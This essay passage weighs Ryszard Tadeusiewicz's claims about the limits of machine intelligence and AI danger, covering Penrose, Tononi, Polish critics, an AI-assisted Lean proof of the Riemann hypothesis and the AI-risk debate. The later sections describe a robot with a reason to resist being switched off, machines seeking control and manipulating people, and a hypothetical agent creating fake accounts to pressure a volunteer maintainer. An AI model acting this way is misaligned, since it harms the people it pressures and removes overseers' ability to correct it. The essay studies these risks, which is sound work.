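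Even if Penrose were right, he wouldn't have found a limit in principle in the sense used here, because his argument applies only to computers. He allowed that people might one day build a device that uses the same non-computable physics as the brain, and such a device would also be a machine.

### Two theories of consciousness

Tadeusiewicz says some writers also use the work of the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi to claim that AI doesn't exist because it is fundamentally impossible. He calls Edelman's work very valuable, especially for connecting brain activity with the psychology of consciousness, but he objects to people who mechanically apply its conclusions to AI.

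Edelman's "neural Darwinism" holds that the brain develops by selection. As the brain grows, it forms many different groups of connected nerve cells. Experience strengthens the useful groups, and constant two-way signalling coordinates them. Edelman thought this made the brain very unlike a computer running a program. But he and his colleagues also built the Darwin series of robots, whose simulated nervous systems followed these principles, and he thought people might one day build a conscious artefact. The impossibility of AI therefore does not follow from his biology alone.

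Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integration, meaning how far a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The theory measures integration with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is zero for a network whose signals run only forwards. Tononi and Christof Koch argued in 2015 that an ordinary digital computer would have hardly any consciousness, even if it simulated a human brain perfectly and behaved exactly like a person.

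That is a strong claim, and many researchers reject it. But it counts against using the theory to set a ceiling on intelligence, because an unconscious computer that could behave exactly like a person could solve every problem that person could. Tadeusiewicz is right to be cautious here, but the reason he and Iszkowski give is poor. They write that Edelman's Nobel Prize, for discovering the structure of antibodies, doesn't entitle him to give binding opinions on consciousness. That is true, but Edelman then spent decades working on the brain.

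### Two more views from Poland

Piórkowski and Gajer (2025), two researchers at Tadeusiewicz's university, used unsolved mathematical problems as a test of what machines could do. In *AI is coming, czyli swobodne rozważania nad sztuczną inteligencją* ("AI is coming, or free reflections on artificial intelligence"), submitted in August 2025, they wrote that there was absolutely no chance of any existing AI system proving the Riemann hypothesis. They added that nobody in their right mind would claim that AI could already solve any of the Millennium Problems, seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000.

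They are careful to describe only a present limit, and they leave open how many more waves of enthusiasm for AI must pass before machines are ready for such problems. They count three waves for neural networks: one in the 1960s, one that followed a new training method in 1986 and peaked in the 1990s, and the recent deep learning boom. Disappointment followed each of the first two. Their history also gives reason to be wary of confident claims about limits. They recall that in the early 2000s the general view was that neural networks were unsuitable for translation, and they go on to praise DeepL, a translation program that uses them.

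They think that some translation problems have no general solution. Polish has one ordinary word for "grandfather", *dziadek*, while Swedish uses *morfar* for a mother's father and *farfar* for a father's father. If the Polish text doesn't show which grandfather is meant, a program has to guess. A human translator would also have to guess, or ask somebody, because the information isn't in the text. This limit therefore isn't specific to machines.

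Włodzisław Duch, who works on computing and the brain at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, thinks the limits of human intelligence matter more than those of machine intelligence. In *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities*, Duch (2023) argues that people can read only a tiny fragment of what matters on any subject, and that modern cultures have become too complex for us to understand. His example of machine creativity is a move that AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, played against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. No human would have played it, and people learned something new from it about a game they had played for thousands of years. Duch concludes that complex reasoning is better left to AI.

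He goes too far in saying that AI "has no limitations" in using available information, since every computer has finite memory and time. His position on brains is more careful. In a May 2026 lecture, *AI in Science, Medicine and Society*, Duch (2026) described thinking as transitions between brain states, and computer hardware as another substrate for it, without the constraints of a biological brain. If the pattern of transitions is all that matters, it's not obvious why only living cells could produce it. Penrose and Tononi disagree, Penrose because he thinks a computer couldn't reproduce the transitions, and Tononi because he thinks it could do so without being conscious.

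Duch also cited test scores of a kind that Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz lacked in 2023, when they complained that artificial intelligence had no agreed measure. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, experts with doctorates in the relevant field score 65 to 74 per cent. Duch's slides give 95.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test score isn't a general measure of intelligence, but it is hard to call such a system a toy for people who like novelties, which is roughly how the two men had described ChatGPT.

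### The Riemann hypothesis

Fifteen months after Piórkowski and Gajer submitted their article, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers, and it tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number.

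On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had worked on with Claude, the company's language model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland had already compiled all 175,187 modules without an error (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

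This shows how little we can infer about the following year from a present limit, though it doesn't strictly refute Piórkowski and Gajer, who were writing about the systems of August 2025. They weren't unusually pessimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

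MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, beginning with a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. The work took months, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore evidence of a machine making an original contribution to a joint project, but weaker evidence of one creating a theory by itself.

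Other results needed much less guidance. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). In September, OpenAI had also announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Problems (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*), and a dispute about credit followed.

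Together these results remove most of the advantage that Tadeusiewicz gave the brain in 2011, at least in mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, so the objection that the machines only recombined what people had written could be made about humans too. Nobody proves a theorem from nothing, and Tadeusiewicz allowed for that with the word "seemingly".

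The parrot comparison combines a description of how language models work with a judgement about what they can achieve. The description is still partly right, because these models produce text piece by piece according to probabilities. But the judgement has proved wrong, since a program that could only repeat fragments of existing texts couldn't have contributed a crucial new step to a proof that nobody had found in 167 years. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made this point in the title of a blog post, "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis".

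Tadeusiewicz's doubt about enlarging models is harder to judge, because developers have changed several things at once. According to figures Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz quote, OpenAI's models grew from 117 million adjustable numbers in 2018 to a reported 1.7 trillion in 2023, about fourteen thousand times as many. Since then, developers have also relied on further training and on letting models work longer on each problem. Kinas (2026), who helped to build the Polish language model Bielik, argues in *AI na progu 2026* ("AI on the threshold of 2026") that progress is shifting from size towards better-designed systems. If so, Tadeusiewicz may have been right that size alone wouldn't be enough, although he was wrong to call the whole approach a blind alley.

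Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a checker can reject every wrong step. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can test conclusively. That covers a great deal, but not a judge's sentence or a piece of music.

Mistakes are harder to correct in the physical world, where a robot can't undo a collision. In their 2023 articles, Tadeusiewicz and Iszkowski recalled the golden maidens of the *Iliad*, machines that could walk, sing and serve guests, and said that such robots would be hard to build even today. That same year, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, described a drone that flew itself with a small neural network, an onboard camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The network had learned mostly in simulation, so its skill didn't come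 from recombining text. But racing is a much narrower task than serving guests, and the drone couldn't recover from a crash the way human pilots sometimes did. Its success shows that fast physical skill doesn't require a living brain, but leaves open how general a robot's abilities can become.

None of this bears on Penrose's argument. If a statement has a proof in a formal system, a program that lists all possible proofs will eventually reach it, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. So Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from proving the Riemann hypothesis, if it has a proof. The theorem does matter when checking proofs. Two of the checkers that the Lean and Mathlib communities used come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof, but that guarantee is relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Mathematicians believe that set theory is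 consistent but can't prove it without assuming something at least as doubtful, so they face much the same limit as the computer.

The proof is good evidence that Claude understood what it was doing, if understanding means being able to use ideas correctly in a new situation. It is no evidence of understanding in the sense of a conscious grasp of why the theorem is true, because Lean checks only the steps. People don't have that grasp yet either. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas.

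## Whether a machine unlike a brain can be dangerous

In an April 2022 lecture, Tadeusiewicz said that machines would soon overtake people intellectually but that AI would not threaten people directly. The problem he did see was unemployment, which he called an indirect effect. Many people who fear AI also expect machines to overtake people, but they conclude that the threat is direct.

### From overtaking to "no direct threat"

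His slides don't spell out the argument. He remarked that there is a lot of fantasy about AI and little solid knowledge, and he invited the audience to judge AI as it really is, not as science fiction portrays it. He dismissed two famous critics as non-specialists, added that one should be cautious all the same, and gave his opinion. To turn this into an argument, we have to fill in the middle:

1. Machines will soon be more intelligent than people. (He states this.)
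2. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself turn a machine against people. (Unstated.)
3. Machines will pursue only the goals people give them, and people will choose and express those goals well. (Unstated.)
4. If a machine goes wrong anyway, people will notice in time and be able to stop it. (Unstated.)
5. AI will therefore not threaten people directly. (He states this.)

In 2023, Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz compared an American legal definition of AI, which refers to goals defined by humans, with one the European Parliament had just adopted, which refers only to explicit or hidden goals. They objected that the European version left out the essential phrase about people setting the goals. Their objection suggests that they thought of goals as something people supply, but it doesn't show that people will supply good ones, or that a trained network will end up with exactly the goals its makers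 intended.

The word "directly" also needs explaining. Tadeusiewicz was answering whether AI could threaten civilisation, so he presumably wasn't denying that it can cause fatal accidents. The slides mention that AI runs in robots and automated cars, and a car can kill a pedestrian it fails to recognise. It is less clear how he would classify a person who uses AI to attack a power grid. If that counts as an indirect threat because a human started it, his claim is easier to defend but much less reassuring.

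Tadeusiewicz doesn't use another common argument for thinking that intelligent machines would be harmless, which is that they lack drives or a will of their own. He doesn't say whether machines could have drives, a will or consciousness in the 2022 slides, his two 2023 articles or his October 2025 interview. The closest he comes is a diagram in the slides that lists "understanding/intentionality" among the abilities of an intelligent being, with the caption "I can do that too!" Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a thought is about something, which doesn't imply wanting anything.

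### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz, 33,711 people had signed by 22 September.

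The two engineers called the letter naive and thought it showed a lack of solid knowledge about AI. They argued that text generators fill our screens with output but have no direct influence on decisions or actions that affect people. In their view, harm begins when "less reasonable" users with the power to make decisions adopt the output uncritically. They stressed that even then, the decisions are the users' own.

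This fits how Tadeusiewicz has thought about neural networks since the 1990s, when he told people to check every answer his networks gave them. He takes a similar view of social media and phones. In Domena (2025), Kniaź asked him whether digital enslavement threatens us. He agreed that global corporations increasingly influence what we do, but insisted that we are working hard towards this enslavement ourselves. He described bus passengers all busy with their phones and students who no longer chat between classes.

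The argument is incomplete as a reply to the letter, though. The signatories were worried about systems more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody had trained yet, while the engineers wrote about the "present" effects of AI, so both could be right. The letter also raised the dangers of propaganda and of losing jobs to machines, and Tadeusiewicz shares both worries.

The engineers admitted that their claim holds only if people don't hand their judgement over to the generator. But the condition can also fail without anyone being persuaded of anything. A programmer can write a small program that reads the model's output and carries out any command it contains in an agreed format. The program then adds the result to the model's input, the model produces the next command, and so on. A system like this is called an agent. The model still only generates text, but the program acts on that text by sending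 e-mails, changing files or spending money. The condition was already weakening when Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz published their article online on 30 November 2023, because OpenAI had begun connecting ChatGPT to other programs through plug-ins in March of that year.

Their own article contains examples that don't fit the claim. In one, Joanna Stern, a journalist at the Wall Street Journal, made a digital double of herself. The two engineers write that the double logged in to her bank and gave instructions, which the bank's system accepted and carried out. Stern herself reported only that her cloned voice got past the bank's automatic voice check. In either version, another program was fooled, rather than an unreasonable user.

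The other, more serious example is a passage on cybersecurity, in which they predict that AI systems will soon be fighting each other across computer networks. Attackers will use them to find weak points, and defenders will use them to respond faster than people can. They add that this could keep escalating until the only way to stop it is to cut off the electricity. This is hard to reconcile with AI that merely fills screens, and it casts doubt on the unstated assumption that people will be able to step in calmly when something goes wrong.

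### Outsiders and insiders

Tadeusiewicz's other reply is that some of the people giving the warnings have not worked on AI. In the 2022 slides he writes that Stephen Hawking was an outstanding astrophysicist whose only contact with AI was using it to communicate, and that Elon Musk built reusable rockets but had not worked on AI. In October 2023 he made the same complaint about scientists who speak very confidently about AI but have never built it or used it professionally.

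He is right about Hawking but only partly right about Musk. Musk isn't an AI researcher, but he helped found OpenAI in 2015 and runs a car company that develops self-driving software. The bigger problem is that Tadeusiewicz names Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the slide and then ignores him. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook at universities around the world. Anyone who discounts Hawking's warning because he wasn't an AI expert should take Russell's seriously.

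Russell's argument doesn't depend on machines being like people. A very capable robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Russell concludes that the danger comes from giving a capable machine a fixed goal that leaves out something we care about. He therefore wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to let us correct them. His argument challenges the assumption that human-given goals are safe, and Tadeusiewicz's remarks about astrophysicists don't address it.

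The letter that Russell and Hawking signed was also very different from the one Tadeusiewicz describes. In 2022 he wrote that it presented AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and in 2023 that it called for work on AI to be abandoned. The Future of Life Institute published it in January 2015 under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories called the potential benefits huge, mentioned the end of disease and poverty, and didn't ask anyone to stop working on AI. They recommended more research on making AI reliable and useful, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

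A month earlier, Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, which was much more alarming than what the letter said. Tadeusiewicz may have read that warning into the letter. He may also have been thinking of another open letter from the same institute, published in July 2015, which called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons, but neither would justify his description.

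The January letter was so mild that signing it doesn't show that somebody expected a catastrophe. Yann LeCun signed it and has since been one of the best-known critics of such fears. The 2023 documents are better evidence. The engineers name Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as signatories of the pause letter, but they don't mention Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose names headed the list. John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, also signed.

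This is awkward for Tadeusiewicz, who admires Hopfield. In his slides about the 2024 Nobel Prizes, *Powstanie i rozwój metod sieci neuronowych wpłynęły zasadniczo na rozwój sztucznej inteligencji* ("The origin and development of neural network methods fundamentally influenced the development of artificial intelligence"), he credits Hopfield with the courage to revive the field in 1982, after more than ten years in which researchers could lose their jobs for working on it. According to Domena, when Kniaź asked which names belonged among the greats of computing, Tadeusiewicz chose the four scientists who won Nobel Prizes in 2024 for work connected with neural networks. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

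The warnings may still be wrong, since experts disagree and people who build a technology aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects on society. But the claim that the warnings come from outsiders was already false in 2022.

### Hinton's comparison of brains and digital networks

Hinton is the most interesting opponent for Tadeusiewicz because he too spent his career studying both brains and artificial networks. For decades he assumed that making the networks more like brains would make them better. In 2023 he decided that digital networks might already be better designed than brains, left Google and began to warn about them. He explained his reasoning that May in a Cambridge lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence*.

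According to Hinton, the central difference is that a digital network can be copied exactly. In a made-up example, two computers run identical copies of a network in which one weight is 0.50. One copy trains on medical texts and calculates that this weight should rise by 0.04, while the other trains on legal texts and calculates a fall of 0.02. The computers average the two changes and set the weight to 0.51 in both copies. They do the same with every other weight, and after many steps each copy has learned from both sets of texts. With thousands of copies, the network can learn from far more material than anyone could read in a lifetime.

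Brains can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two are wired alike and the strength of a synapse in one would be no use in another. People have to put what they know into words, and their listeners have to change their own synapses until they can produce similar words. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, whereas copies of a large network can exchange around a trillion numbers at a time. In 2011 Tadeusiewicz compared the speed and cell count of one machine with those of one brain. Hinton compares how fast groups of machines and groups of brains can learn, and here being unlike a brain is an advantage.

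So far this shows only that machines may become much more capable than people, which Tadeusiewicz also expected. To explain why they might be dangerous, Hinton adds that people will want machines that can carry out long tasks, and that such machines have to set their own intermediate goals. Getting more control is a useful intermediate goal for almost any task, and a machine doesn't need feelings to pursue it. A chess program protects its queen without wanting anything, because losing the queen usually makes it harder to win. Hinton also expects that machines much cleverer than us would be good at manipulating people, so they could do a great deal of harm with words alone.

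That last point is central to the 2023 argument about text generators. In a 1997 lecture on "information smog", which he recalled in Domena, Tadeusiewicz warned that people spread false information online to make others do things they don't want to do, from buying a certain cheese to electing a certain politician. He and Hinton therefore agree that text can cause harm through the people who read it. Tadeusiewicz holds the careless reader responsible, but Hinton doubts that even a careful reader could resist a sufficiently clever writer.

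Hinton's argument about how machines share learning is stronger than his argument that they will seek control. Training on many computers at once does work roughly as he describes, but a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so what one copy learns in a conversation doesn't instantly reach the others. Even if control is useful for most tasks, not every capable machine will necessarily seek it. Developers can train a model to respect limits, but we have to test how reliably that training works.

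Tadeusiewicz's slides on the Nobel Prizes would have been a natural place to reply to Hinton's warnings, but he doesn't mention them there. He says that Hinton introduced deep learning, and that researchers generally adopted the standard method of training networks with many layers only after Hinton presented it. He concludes that Hinton deserved the prize, though he feels sorry for Paul Werbos, whom he credits with inventing the method. Hinton's warnings were already public. On the day of the announcement, Stippinger (2024) noted in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* that Hinton had answered journalists' questions about his concerns.

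### When text generators act

By 2026 language models were routinely working as agents, so the condition behind the 2023 argument no longer holds. Suppose a company tells an agent to get its code accepted into a public software project, and the volunteer who maintains the project refuses. The agent could open several accounts under fake names to pressure the volunteer.

Here the volunteer hasn't asked a machine for advice, and nobody at the company has chosen the method or read the messages, so the harm doesn't depend on a careless reader. Tadeusiewicz's advice to check every answer is also harder to follow, because an agent may carry out hundreds of steps before anybody looks.

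Tadeusiewicz could correctly reply that humans are still responsible, because the company set the goal and connected the agent to the internet. This supports his emphasis on human decisions, but knowing whom to blame afterwards doesn't protect the volunteer. The people at the company also may not be the "less reasonable" users he worried about. They may have given a sensible instruction and failed to foresee how the agent would carry it out.

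To prevent this, people have to notice what an agent is doing and stop it in time, and the tools for that are still imperfect. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team didn't yet consider monitors of a model's internal activity reliable enough to be the main safeguard. But pestering a volunteer is far less serious than threatening civilisation, and an imagined case isn't evidence of how often real agents misbehave.

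A machine may also be safe as long as it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but that safety would end as machines improve, and Tadeusiewicz had no doubt in 2022 that they would soon overtake us. To keep both of his statements, he would need to show that people can give such machines the right goals or stop them when they go wrong, which he did not do.
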